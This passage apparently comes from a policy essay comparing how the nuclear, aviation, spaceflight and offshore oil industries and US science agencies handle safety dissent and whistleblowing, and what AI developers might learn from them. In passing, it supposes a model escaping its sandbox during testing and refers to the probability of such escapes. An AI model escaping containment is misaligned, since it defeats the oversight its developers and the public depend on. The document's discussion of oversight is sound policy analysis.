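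## Dissent and reporting in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight

David Robinson compared OpenAI to nuclear plants and airports, which have had decades to work out what to do when an engineer thinks something is unsafe and her managers disagree. NASA has had to learn from two disasters, both of which its engineers or contractors had worried about beforehand. Most of the protections that came out of this experience cover reports to a manager or a regulator and do little for an employee who criticises her employer in public.

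### Nuclear whistleblower law

Congress gave American nuclear workers whistleblower protection in 1978, in what is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The current text, reproduced in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, bars employers from punishing an employee who reports an alleged violation of nuclear safety law to the employer, refuses to take part in one, testifies to Congress or in an official proceeding, or helps to enforce the law. It also covers employees of contractors and subcontractors, and the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants.

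An employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which applies the same contributing-factor standard that courts use under SB 53. If she wins, she can get her job back, with lost pay, damages and legal costs. If the department has not reached a final decision within a year, she can go to a federal court.

Congress also required the NRC to treat a reported hazard separately from the employee's retaliation case. The NRC may not delay dealing with a serious hazard because a retaliation case is pending, or treat a finding of no retaliation as a sign that the hazard isn't real. AI has no equivalent rule. The public argument over OpenAI's October dismissals has mostly been about whether three researchers broke the rules, and no outside body has a duty to find out whether they were right about the company's models.

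The list of protected acts does not mention journalists or the public. Its last item covers assisting "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear safety laws. A lawyer could argue that this includes a newspaper interview, but an employee who relied on that argument would be taking a considerable risk.

The NRC has its own rule against retaliation, 10 CFR 50.7. The Labor Department can compensate the employee, while the NRC can fine the plant or act against its licence. Under the rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an employer can still dismiss or discipline a whistleblower "for legitimate reasons". In 1984, six years after Congress acted, the NRC sent plants a reminder because some recent complaints suggested that not all employers knew about the rule.

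The rule also forbids employment contracts and settlements that would discourage employees from reporting, and the NRC repeats this ban in its regulations on transporting radioactive material. A nuclear plant would break the rule if it required staff to get its consent before talking to the regulator, as the SEC complaint alleged OpenAI did.

The contractor in the earlier example, who saw a model escape from its sandbox, would be much better protected from retaliation if he tested reactor parts. But section 211 works as well as it does partly because nuclear plants must follow so many rules. A technician who sees someone test a valve for too short a time can usually name the requirement that the test failed to meet. No regulator has decided how long a hacking exercise should last, so the engineer who objects to a two-hour limit has no violation to allege.

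### Chilled work environments

The NRC also tries to keep workers from becoming afraid to speak up. In a policy statement, the NRC (1996) warned that retaliation can have a chilling effect on other workers. It expects plants to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns. It values concerns raised with managers or with the agency "regardless of the merits of the concern", according to the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*.

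The NRC expects plants to make staff feel free to speak, but this is not a binding requirement. Its 2005 guidance, *Safety Conscious Work Environment*, did not oblige plants to do anything specific. However, inspectors check whether staff feel free to speak, and the agency publishes a letter when they find that staff don't.

One such letter is the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), which the agency sent on October 13 to Holtec, a company preparing to restart a reactor in Michigan. Inspectors had interviewed staff and reviewed records over the summer. They found no violations, and most employees felt free to raise concerns. But people in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to use every available channel because they feared retaliation. The plant's leaders had had chances to notice the problem from information in its own complaint systems, and their efforts to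 fix it had not worked.

The NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter and have an independent organisation find out how far the fear had spread. Holtec had 30 days to submit a plan, including how it would check whether its remedies were working. The agency remained confident that the plant could restart safely, because other people check the two departments' work.

The NRC could step in without anyone having lost a job, which is the main advantage over a retaliation statute. The inspectors also looked at departments separately. A survey of the whole plant might have found that most staff felt free to speak and missed the trouble in quality assurance, whose job is to find other people's mistakes. An AI developer with thousands of employees could easily miss trouble in a small safety team in the same way.

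Finding out whether employees are afraid to raise concerns takes interviews and some skill but little knowledge of reactors, so an AI developer could hire outsiders to do it. The regulator's power to insist on a remedy would be harder to reproduce. *Chillin’ at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes the case of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered serious damage to the lid of the reactor vessel in 2002. The owner had finished the repairs by late 2003, but the NRC kept the reactor shut until the following spring because the company had not made enough progress on its safety culture. Nobody currently has the power to keep an AI model off the market on the grounds that the people who tested it are afraid to raise concerns.

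### How the NRC's own staff disagree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two formal procedures for employees who think the agency is wrong, described in an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018). An employee who helps to write or review a draft can file a "non-concurrence", in which she refuses to approve the draft and gives her reasons. An employee who disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted can file a "differing professional opinion".

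Under the NRC's (2023) directive on differing professional opinions, the person who filed the opinion helps to choose a panel of employees who know the subject. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and must explain the decision to the dissenter. The agency aims to finish this process within 135 business days. The dissenter can then appeal, in most cases to the agency's chief executive, and the agency aims to finish the appeal within another 77 business days. Contractors can also use the procedure, and the NRC may pay for the time they spend writing their objections.

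OpenAI promises no such deadlines or appeals for safety concerns. But an NRC decision and appeal would take about ten months if the agency used all the time it allows itself, and an AI developer may replace a model before then. Industry also finds the procedure slow. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which wants faster licensing, recommends scaling the response to the importance of the issue and resolving more disagreements before they reach senior managers.

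The procedure is for rare cases. The NRC makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year and, by Lochbaum's count, receives fewer than a dozen differing professional opinions. Harrison warns against reading much into such numbers, because filings can fall when managers listen or when staff have given up. His interviewees thought the agency would keep both procedures even if neither ever changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal answer.

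#### The Diablo Canyon dissent

Michael Peck was the NRC's chief resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, gave the agency new research on the local geology. Peck wrote in his *Differing Professional Opinion* that the company had concluded that three nearby faults could shake the plant much harder than the earthquake in its original "design basis", the set of conditions it must be able to withstand.

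Peck argued that the plant was operating outside the terms of its licence, and that the NRC had not followed its own rules in response. He did not predict a disaster. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* summarises his two technical complaints, which were that the company had not fully worked out whether an earthquake on one of the faults could damage vital equipment, and that some of its analysis used methods the NRC did not accept.

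Peck filed a non-concurrence in 2012. In mid-2013 he filed a differing professional opinion, which the NRC passed to Eric Leeds, the director of its reactor office. Leeds ruled against him after a panel reviewed the case. Peck appealed, and in September 2014 the agency's executive director upheld the decision.

The NRC considered the plant safe because an older analysis of a larger offshore fault had concluded that the plant could survive stronger shaking than the three faults were likely to produce. Peck replied that the older analysis used more lenient assumptions and had never replaced the original requirement. The two sides could therefore agree about most of the geology and still disagree about which standard the plant had to meet.

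Peck had asked for the dissent to be public, but the public learned of it only in August 2014, when the Associated Press reported it. In *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety*, the campaign group Friends of the Earth accused the NRC of suppressing the dissent for more than a year. NRC staff hurried to publish the case file the day after the final ruling because they expected a lot of interest.

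Peck gave a milder account in *Summary of diablo canyon dpo sep 2014* (2014), writing that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. He had not lost his job over the dissent, and by the time the case became public he was teaching at an NRC training centre. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains* adds that he had identified no immediate or significant safety issue.

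Peck lost, and the plant kept running throughout the dispute. But anyone can now read his argument alongside the agency's answer and decide who was right, which outsiders cannot do for any of the disputes at OpenAI. An AI developer could similarly publish a serious internal objection to a safety case along with its reply. Readers would find that harder to judge, because Peck could compare the expected shaking with a figure in the plant's licence, while AI developers have no agreed limit on the probability of a model escaping.

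#### Whether staff trust the procedures

The NRC has surveyed its staff about speaking up for more than twenty years, and the results are not very reassuring.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | All staff | 15% would not file a differing professional opinion; 18% thought filing one would hurt a career; 61% thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal |
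| 2013 | People who had filed non-concurrences | 75% said they received poor performance reviews afterwards |
| 2015 | All staff | 64% thought people could take the truth up the chain without fear; 68% could raise any concern without fear; 20% had heard of someone who met a negative reaction in the past year |
| 2020 | All staff (2,132 of 2,802 replied) | No favourable majority for the dissent procedures |

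The 75% figure comes from Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). It is the most alarming figure but also among the weakest, because the survey was voluntary and covered only people who had used the procedure. People who felt mistreated had more reason to reply, and the survey can't show whether a poor review was a punishment.

Even fewer people responded to the surveys about differing professional opinions. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, calculated that about nine people answered the agency's 2013 survey of those who had filed one. In 2016, 100% of respondents reported negative consequences, but he acknowledges that there may have been only one respondent.

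The surveys of all staff are much better evidence. They show that most employees trusted the agency but that a large minority did not. That minority matters because sometimes only one or two people can see a flaw.

Lochbaum, who worked on nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, noticed that the results of the NRC's 2012 staff survey were similar to those from the Davis-Besse plant while the NRC was keeping it shut. 70% of Davis-Besse workers felt free to raise concerns with management, and 69% of NRC staff were willing to use the agency's procedures. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but he had a fair complaint that the agency held plants to a standard it did not apply to itself.

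In the 2020 survey for the NRC Office of the Inspector General, non-supervisory employees thought significantly less of the dissent procedures than staff as a whole, while senior managers thought far better of them. NRC staff were comfortable disagreeing with their immediate colleagues, so the fear was mostly about what happened when a disagreement went higher up. A similar gap between senior managers and other staff probably exists at AI developers. An executive who tells reporters that staff can speak freely may sincerely believe it and still be wrong about employees several levels below.

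Making dissent more visible may help. Harrison reports that survey results improved at the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre after it made differing opinions much easier for staff to see. He gives no figures, and other things may have changed at the same time.

The NRC polices gag clauses at nuclear plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* (2024) found that the agency's own nondisclosure agreements with federal employees did not comply with the law that protects their right to blow the whistle. An AI developer could likewise promise to respect whistleblowers while its contracts restrict them, so checking that promise requires reading the contracts.

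Staff now also have reason to doubt the people who would hear an appeal. ProPublica (2026) reports that President Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 after Hanson spoke about the importance of the agency's independence. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the agency lost 443 employees and gained 57. An engineer who thinks a rule change is unsafe can still file a dissent, but may not know who will be there to review it.

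Written objections can be useful even when managers reject all of them. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked the NRC about its plan to revise 47 regulations. They requested every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion that staff had filed about the plan, along with management's replies. They could request these files because they knew such files existed. A legislator who wanted the equivalent from an AI developer would first have to find out whether any written objections existed.

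### NASA's confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA pilots did not receive the warning.

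The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes. Many pilots were unwilling to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, therefore began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf in 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can send NASA reports of what went wrong. Experienced aviation specialists read each report and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details, add many of the reports to a public database and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. In recent years, NASA has received roughly 100,000 reports a year.

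The date stamp is valuable. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend the reporter's licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
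- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The immunity therefore covers only honest mistakes that did little harm, the ones people would otherwise keep quiet about. It also binds only the FAA. An airline that learned of a mistake could still discipline the pilot, so she depends on NASA's confidentiality for protection from her employer.

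AI developers presumably have many small accidents of this kind. An engineer might leave a test environment connected to the internet for an afternoon, notice, and fix it without telling anyone. If people at three companies made the same error with the same software, a shared reporting system could reveal the pattern before a model exploited it. Without one, each company would see only its own case, as United did in 1974.

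Two features of aviation reporting, immunity and anonymity, would be hard to copy in AI. AI engineers have no licence that a regulator could suspend, so a regulator's promise of immunity would mean little to them. Employers would have to promise not to punish honest reports, and engineers would have to believe them. Anonymity is easier in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft into the same airports. A report about strange behaviour in an unreleased model could narrow the source to a team of ten people, and removing enough detail to hide the reporter might leave nothing useful.

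The system also isn't designed for the disagreements that have caused the most trouble at AI developers. When a pilot misreads an altitude, everyone agrees that it was a mistake. But an engineer who objects to releasing a model thinks her managers are making a mistake, and they already know about the release. The public can read the pilots' reports only after NASA has decided what to remove, so publishing them is quite different from allowing unvetted criticism.

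### AIR21 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Congress passed a whistleblower law for aviation employees in 2000 as part of an act called AIR21. It protects employees who tell their employer or the federal government about violations of aviation safety rules. The burden of proof is the same as in the nuclear statute, but employees cannot take a delayed case to a federal court for a fresh hearing. They have 90 days to file a complaint, a deadline that the federal AI bill would adopt. The statute does not mention disclosures to the press.

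Retaliation complaints can take years to resolve. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's factory in South Carolina, filed a complaint in 2017 alleging retaliation for reporting defects. It was still unresolved when he died in March 2024.

AIR21 originally covered airlines and their contractors but did not clearly protect people who designed and built aircraft. Congress extended it to manufacturers in December 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a sensor.

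The FAA does not have enough staff to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's engineers approve parts of the design on its behalf. At Boeing, these engineers depend on the company for their pay but are supposed to represent the FAA when they certify a design. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, described how this arrangement went wrong.

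The committee obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among the engineers with this double role who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The second figure directly measures a chilling effect among people who had a formal duty to be independent.

The committee also found that the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA had not always told the agency what they knew. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of these engineers knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing told the FAA the result.

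Others did speak up inside the company. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, emailed the head of the programme in June 2018 to recommend stopping production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Investigators did not conclude that faulty assembly caused the crashes, so heeding his warning may not have prevented them. But as with the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring, his message reached someone who could act on it, and the company put its schedule first.

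The 2020 law that extended AIR21 also made it illegal for a manufacturer's managers to interfere with engineers who act for the FAA. Boeing reorganised so that those engineers no longer reported to the managers whose designs they were judging. In February 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, because managers could still influence the engineers' salaries and the order in which they would be laid off.

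Safety staff at AI developers are in a similar position. They test a product that their employer badly wants to release, and their employer sets their pay. Much of that pay is in shares whose value may depend on the release. The reforms at Boeing suggest that a separate reporting line helps, and that the managers concerned must also have no control over safety staff's pay.

AI staff are worse off in one way. A Boeing engineer under pressure could tell her manager that giving in would breach her duty to the FAA. An engineer who helps write an AI safety case has no comparable duty to anyone outside the company. Feakins and colleagues' point that aircraft are safe because of decisions throughout their design also applies here. The FAA's standards require manufacturers to analyse what happens when a part fails, so investigators could identify exactly where Boeing's analysis of MCAS had gone wrong.

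### Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA by telephone that it should not launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would be too stiff in the cold to keep hot gas in. The coldest launch so far, with joints at 53°F, had shown the worst leakage.

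NASA's managers objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately, and a senior executive told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so another manager faxed a signed copy from Utah. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

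The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it or that its engineers still opposed it. Mid-level managers had settled the matter without telling them. A rule requiring that serious objections reach the decision-maker, with the objector's name and reasons, might have saved the crew.

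The engineers had also made a weaker case than their data allowed. They mainly discussed the flights with O-ring damage, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission also looked at the flights without damage, and found that O-rings had been damaged on 3 of the 20 launches with joints at 66°F or above and on all 4 launches at 63°F or below.

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of these 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is:

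(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) = 840 / 255,024 ≈ 0.3%

Given the data, someone with no experience of rockets could have done this calculation in a few minutes. The engineers had a few hours to prepare and were presenting to people who wanted to launch. This is a good reason to publish the evidence behind a safety decision well in advance, since insiders may know where the problem lies without being the best people to prove it. But this is easier to see in hindsight, because NASA had many possible problems to worry about and nobody knew beforehand that this was the one to calculate.

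After the accident, McDonald and his colleague Roger Boisjoly told the commission what had happened. Thiokol took away many of McDonald's responsibilities. It restored him after members of Congress threatened the company's contracts, and he went on to lead the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly was isolated at work and never returned from medical leave. Both had testified about a disaster they had tried to prevent, at an official inquiry that drew national attention. An AI employee who warns about something that hasn't happened yet will get less sympathy.

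### Columbia and formal dissent

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing from military telescopes or satellites while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers turned them down, partly because the requests had not come through official channels. Rodney Rocha, an engineer at the Johnson Space Center, drafted an email that described this decision as "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. The damaged wing failed during re-entry on February 1, 2003, and all seven astronauts died.

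The board that investigated the accident identified NASA's culture as one of the causes. It found that managers had made engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the burden should have been on those who thought it safe. The engineers needed images to prove it, but could not get them without first proving that they were needed. A safety case is supposed to prevent this problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer. But an AI company can recreate it by requiring an employee to show that a model is dangerous before the company will pay for the tests that could show it.

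Rocha's email also shows why a channel for dissent has to be ordinary enough that staff will use it. NASA had plenty of posters telling staff to speak up about safety, but it lacked a routine step between arguing with a manager and defying one.

NASA has since adopted a procedure called formal dissent. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or ask for a formal review. For a review, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their separate positions and their reasons. The next level of management decides and gives its reasons in writing, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. NASA also set up technical authorities, engineers and safety officials with their own funding and chain of command, so that a project manager under pressure to launch cannot simply overrule them. According to Harrison, staff can also submit differing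 views anonymously and consult an ombudsman.

The joint statement seems especially useful for AI. The engineer and the head of testing would both sign a statement that each hacking exercise stopped after two hours and that the model will run for twelve. They would then disagree only about whether the difference matters, and the executive who read the document could not later deny knowing about it.

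NASA tested its new openness in 2006. Before the shuttle Discovery launched, NASA's chief engineer and chief of safety both formally recommended against flying because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Both men accepted the decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. NASA discussed the disagreement openly, and the mission succeeded.

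The flight's success does not show that Griffin was right, just as the 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster did not show that the O-rings were sound. But the public knew before the launch that two of NASA's most senior safety officials had objected, and why. NASA survived the embarrassment. AI developers often fear that admitting to such a disagreement would ruin them.

The two officials had advantages that few AI employees share. They were too senior to ignore, their jobs required them to give an independent opinion, and the danger they were arguing about had already destroyed one shuttle. Most AI safety disputes are about harms that have not yet happened, so there is neither a past accident to support the objector nor a long record of safe use to support the executive. Formal dissent gave the officials no right to publish anything. NASA's leaders chose to discuss the objections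 publicly, but if they had preferred to keep a lower-ranking engineer's dissent quiet, the engineer could not have used the procedure to make it public.

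## Offshore workers' role in safety cases and government scientists' right to speak

Two other groups have rights that come closer to Kokotajlo's proposal than formal dissent at NASA does. Workers on British oil and gas platforms can read the safety case through their elected representatives, and the company must consult those representatives when it writes one. Scientists at some US agencies can tell reporters about their findings or give a personal opinion without asking a press officer first.

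### Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked out and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, and 167 people died.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. Government inspectors had visited the platform shortly before the disaster, but he thought their inspections were too superficial to test whether it was safe. His report made 106 recommendations. The energy secretary told Parliament that the main one was for each operator to keep primary responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which a regulator would continuously review (Hansard, 1990). The government also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted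 oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. A company must normally send the regulator its safety case at least six months before a new production platform starts work, and the platform cannot start until the regulator accepts the safety case. The company must review it thoroughly at least every five years. If the regulator orders a revision and finds the result unacceptable, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform must stop operating. The company must follow the safety procedures described in its safety case. Breaking the regulations is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

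AI developers write their safety cases and risk reports under much weaker rules. If a developer published a document promising that an engineer would watch the monitoring program all night, and nobody did, the developer might have broken a law against misleading statements. An offshore platform operator that made a similar lapse would have broken the law just by not following its own procedure.

### What platform workers can do

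Britain had been considering compulsory offshore safety committees since an official report recommended them in 1980. Whyte, Tombs and Smith recount that the government, unions and employers met three times in almost eight years without agreeing, partly because the employers' association opposed letting unions appoint safety representatives. Days after the Piper Alpha disaster, the government announced that it would act within a year.

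The result was *The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989*. Parliament's later changes, including *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, added rights over the safety case. Together they provide that:

- workers, including contractors, can elect safety representatives by secret ballot, with at most 40 workers to each representative;
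- representatives can inspect the platform, investigate complaints and, if two or more of them see an imminent risk of serious injury, report it directly to a government inspector;
- they can see the full safety case, and they receive a summary of it that includes any remedial work and the deadline for it;
- the company must consult them when it prepares, reviews or revises the safety case;
- they get paid time off for this work and for training.

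As first written, the 1989 regulations also let a company withhold information if disclosing it would substantially injure its business, but only if the injury came from something other than the information's effect on health and safety. A company could therefore keep a valuable drilling method secret, but apparently could not hide a cracked pipe to avoid embarrassment. This would be a sensible test for redactions in an AI safety case. The developer in the earlier example could remove a description of how it trained the model, but not the two-hour limit on the hacking exercises, because disclosing the limit would hurt the developer only through what it reveals about safety.

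Representatives have no right to a written answer. The company's safety case must summarise how it consulted them, but it does not have to list their objections. Each operator must also appoint an independent "verifier" to check the equipment that prevents major accidents. The operator does have to record any reservations the verifier expresses about the checking scheme, and consider them before telling the regulator that the equipment is suitable. Extending this rule to the workers' representatives would take very little extra work.

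Cullen wanted the law to protect representatives from reprisals, as it already protected trade unionists (Hansard 1992). Parliament did this in the *Offshore Safety (Protection Against Victimisation) Act 1992*, and similar protection is now part of general employment law. Since 2015, companies have also had to tell employees and contractors how to report a concern to the regulator in confidence.

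Other offshore workers may be less protected. Caitlin Comins, a legal officer at the whistleblowing charity Protect, told Energy Voice that Britain's whistleblowing law excludes the self-employed and does not apply beyond the country's territorial waters. Many platforms are well outside those waters.

### Whether it works

*Offshore Safety Management in the "New Era"* (Whyte, Tombs and Smith, 1995) gives the most detailed account of the early years. It reports a pilot study based on interviews with a small group of offshore workers, so its findings may not be typical. The workers all said that representatives could not raise certain issues in safety committee meetings for fear of reprisal. These tended to be issues that might interrupt production. A complaint about a welder's equipment, however, would get a quick response, which the company could then cite as proof that the system worked.

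Offshore staff work for a few weeks and then go home, and a company's usual reprisal was to tell a worker at the end of a trip that he was "not required back". One safety representative saw a crew lifting heavy equipment with winches designed to carry a person. He asked the platform's manager to stop it, and the manager told him to shut up. When he reached Aberdeen a few days later, he learned that he had lost his job. The contractor in the AI example is exposed to the same kind of reprisal.

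Few of the workers had any serious part in writing a safety case, and some had never heard of one. On one platform, an executive spent half of a one-hour meeting explaining the process, then invited questions from workers who had not seen the document, and nobody asked any. Representatives elsewhere typically received a copy, had between an hour and half a day to read selected parts, and learned that this was their only chance to comment. At another meeting, most workers wanted the lifeboats moved, but the company said it was too late because the safety case was already going through approval.

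A few outspoken representatives kept their jobs. Most interviewees thought the company tolerated them because they could cause more trouble by going to the press or a tribunal. If that is right, the possibility of public criticism protected people who used a private channel. Whyte and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the workers were guessing at managers' motives, but the explanation fits the suggestion that publicity protected Hubinger at Anthropic.

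Later evidence is more positive, though still mixed. SHP's *HSE encouraged by offshore safety-rep findings* (2011) reports on 41 HSE inspections that checked whether companies were following the 1989 regulations. Inspectors were satisfied with 23 platforms and sent formal letters about the other 18. HSE judged general compliance to be good, but representatives had some complaint about consultation in more than half of the inspections. In 13, they felt the company had informed them rather than consulted them, and in another 10 they said consultation could be better.

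In *The offshore installations (safety representatives and safety committee) regulations 1989*, guidance updated in 2024, HSE tells its inspectors that companies have not always consulted workers effectively about changes to safety cases. Some workers also still fear raising concerns. Energy News Bulletin's *Macho offshore scene* quotes a parliamentary committee that heard "troubling evidence about a macho bullying culture". Workers who worried about helicopter safety had been told to leave the industry. The industry's trade body replied that it had seen no evidence for related claims about commercial pressure.

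Burger (2019) consulted companies, safety representatives and inspectors for *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, a review for HSE. Most agreed that safety cases were the most effective way to control major hazards, but those consulted also generally felt that the documents kept growing and were becoming less usable. The industry spent about £43 million moving 320 installations to the 2015 rules, or roughly £134,000 each. A leading AI developer could easily afford that, although the offshore companies were only updating safety cases they already had.

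Energy Voice's *Step Change in Safety releases findings from largest ever workplace survey* describes an industry safety group's 2024 survey of nearly 2,000 workers. The survey found good safety culture at most companies, but fewer than half of respondents knew how their employer compared with others on major hazards. Public safety cases might help workers make that comparison.

Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is weak evidence that the workers' rights helped, because such disasters are rare and the same reforms changed the equipment, regulator and management of platforms. The evidence on consultation is more useful to an AI developer, and suggests that a company can satisfy a duty to consult workers while learning almost nothing, by asking them too late, giving them too little time, or choosing those least likely to object.

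### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

Consultation also fails when the company has already decided that the system is safe. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a pipe carrying very hot air. In the years before the accident, the Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case that should have identified this danger. Haddon-Cave considered it the best chance to prevent the accident.

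He found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. That record was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because engineers had added mid-air refuelling years after the aircraft entered service. AI developers could easily make the same mistake by relying on the safety record of earlier models, which may have had fewer abilities and less access to company systems.

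BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's own team later dealt with the remaining hazards and rated the one that probably destroyed the aircraft as tolerable. The defence company QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, approved BAE Systems' work without reading the reports.

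QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems on paper, but this was of little use because it didn't read the document it was reviewing. Someone with a reason to look for faults could have started by counting the unfinished hazards, which takes no knowledge of aircraft. Publishing a safety case and letting people criticize it freely makes it more likely that at least one such person will look. Everyone might still miss the serious fault, since many competent people had worked near the dangerous pipe over decades without recognizing the danger.

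Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he wanted the people who operate and maintain the equipment to help more in writing them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", because the usual name encourages writers to set out to prove that something is safe. Feakins and colleagues describe much the same problem in AI when they warn about "paper safety".

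### Government scientists who may speak without clearance

British platform workers can see the safety case but have no special right to discuss it in public. By contrast, many US government scientists can speak publicly about their work, but nobody has to consult them before making a decision.

Government scientists need a written policy partly because the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, as the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). The teacher in *Pickering*, by contrast, had written to a newspaper as a citizen. A government climate scientist who presents her research at a conference is doing her job, so her agency could discipline her for it unless another rule prevented it.

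The policies grew out of a dispute at NASA. After the climate scientist James Hansen called for prompt cuts in greenhouse gas emissions in late 2005, officials at headquarters told his press officers to review his lectures, papers and interview requests in advance. Hansen told the New York Times about the restrictions, and within a few months NASA issued a policy allowing its scientists to speak to the media. NASA's inspector general found in 2008 that the headquarters press office had played down or misrepresented climate research for more than a year.

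#### NOAA's conditions

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) forecasts the weather and studies the climate and oceans. It adopted a scientific integrity policy in December 2011, which works together with an older order on public communications from its parent, the Department of Commerce. The main conditions are these:

- **Findings.** Scientists may speak freely to the media and the public about scientific and technical matters based on their official work, including their conclusions. Officials may not tell them to suppress or alter findings.
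- **Protected information.** This freedom does not extend to information that is classified, proprietary or restricted by law.
- **Policy matters.** An official statement that also deals with policy, budgets or management no longer counts as a communication about research, and goes through the ordinary approval process.
- **Personal views.** Scientists may give opinions that go beyond their findings, including opinions on policy, if they make clear that they are not speaking for NOAA or the department.

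The policy gives NOAA scientists more freedom in interviews than in papers. They must still submit written research products for internal approval before publishing them, but reviewers may not refuse approval because of what the research implies for policy, budgets or management.

Most of this would apply easily to an AI developer. The engineer could criticise the two-hour tests, add that she is not speaking for the company, and leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Policy matters would be harder, because the technical question of whether a test was long enough is close to the commercial question of whether to release the model. The personal-views condition deals with this better than a ban on discussing management decisions would.

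#### A hurricane forecast

The policy had its best-known test in September 2019. President Trump wrote that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama, among other states, harder than expected. About 20 minutes later, the National Weather Service office in Birmingham, which is part of NOAA, told the public that Alabama would see no impact from the storm. The forecasters were right, but five days later NOAA put out an unsigned statement criticising them for speaking in absolute terms.

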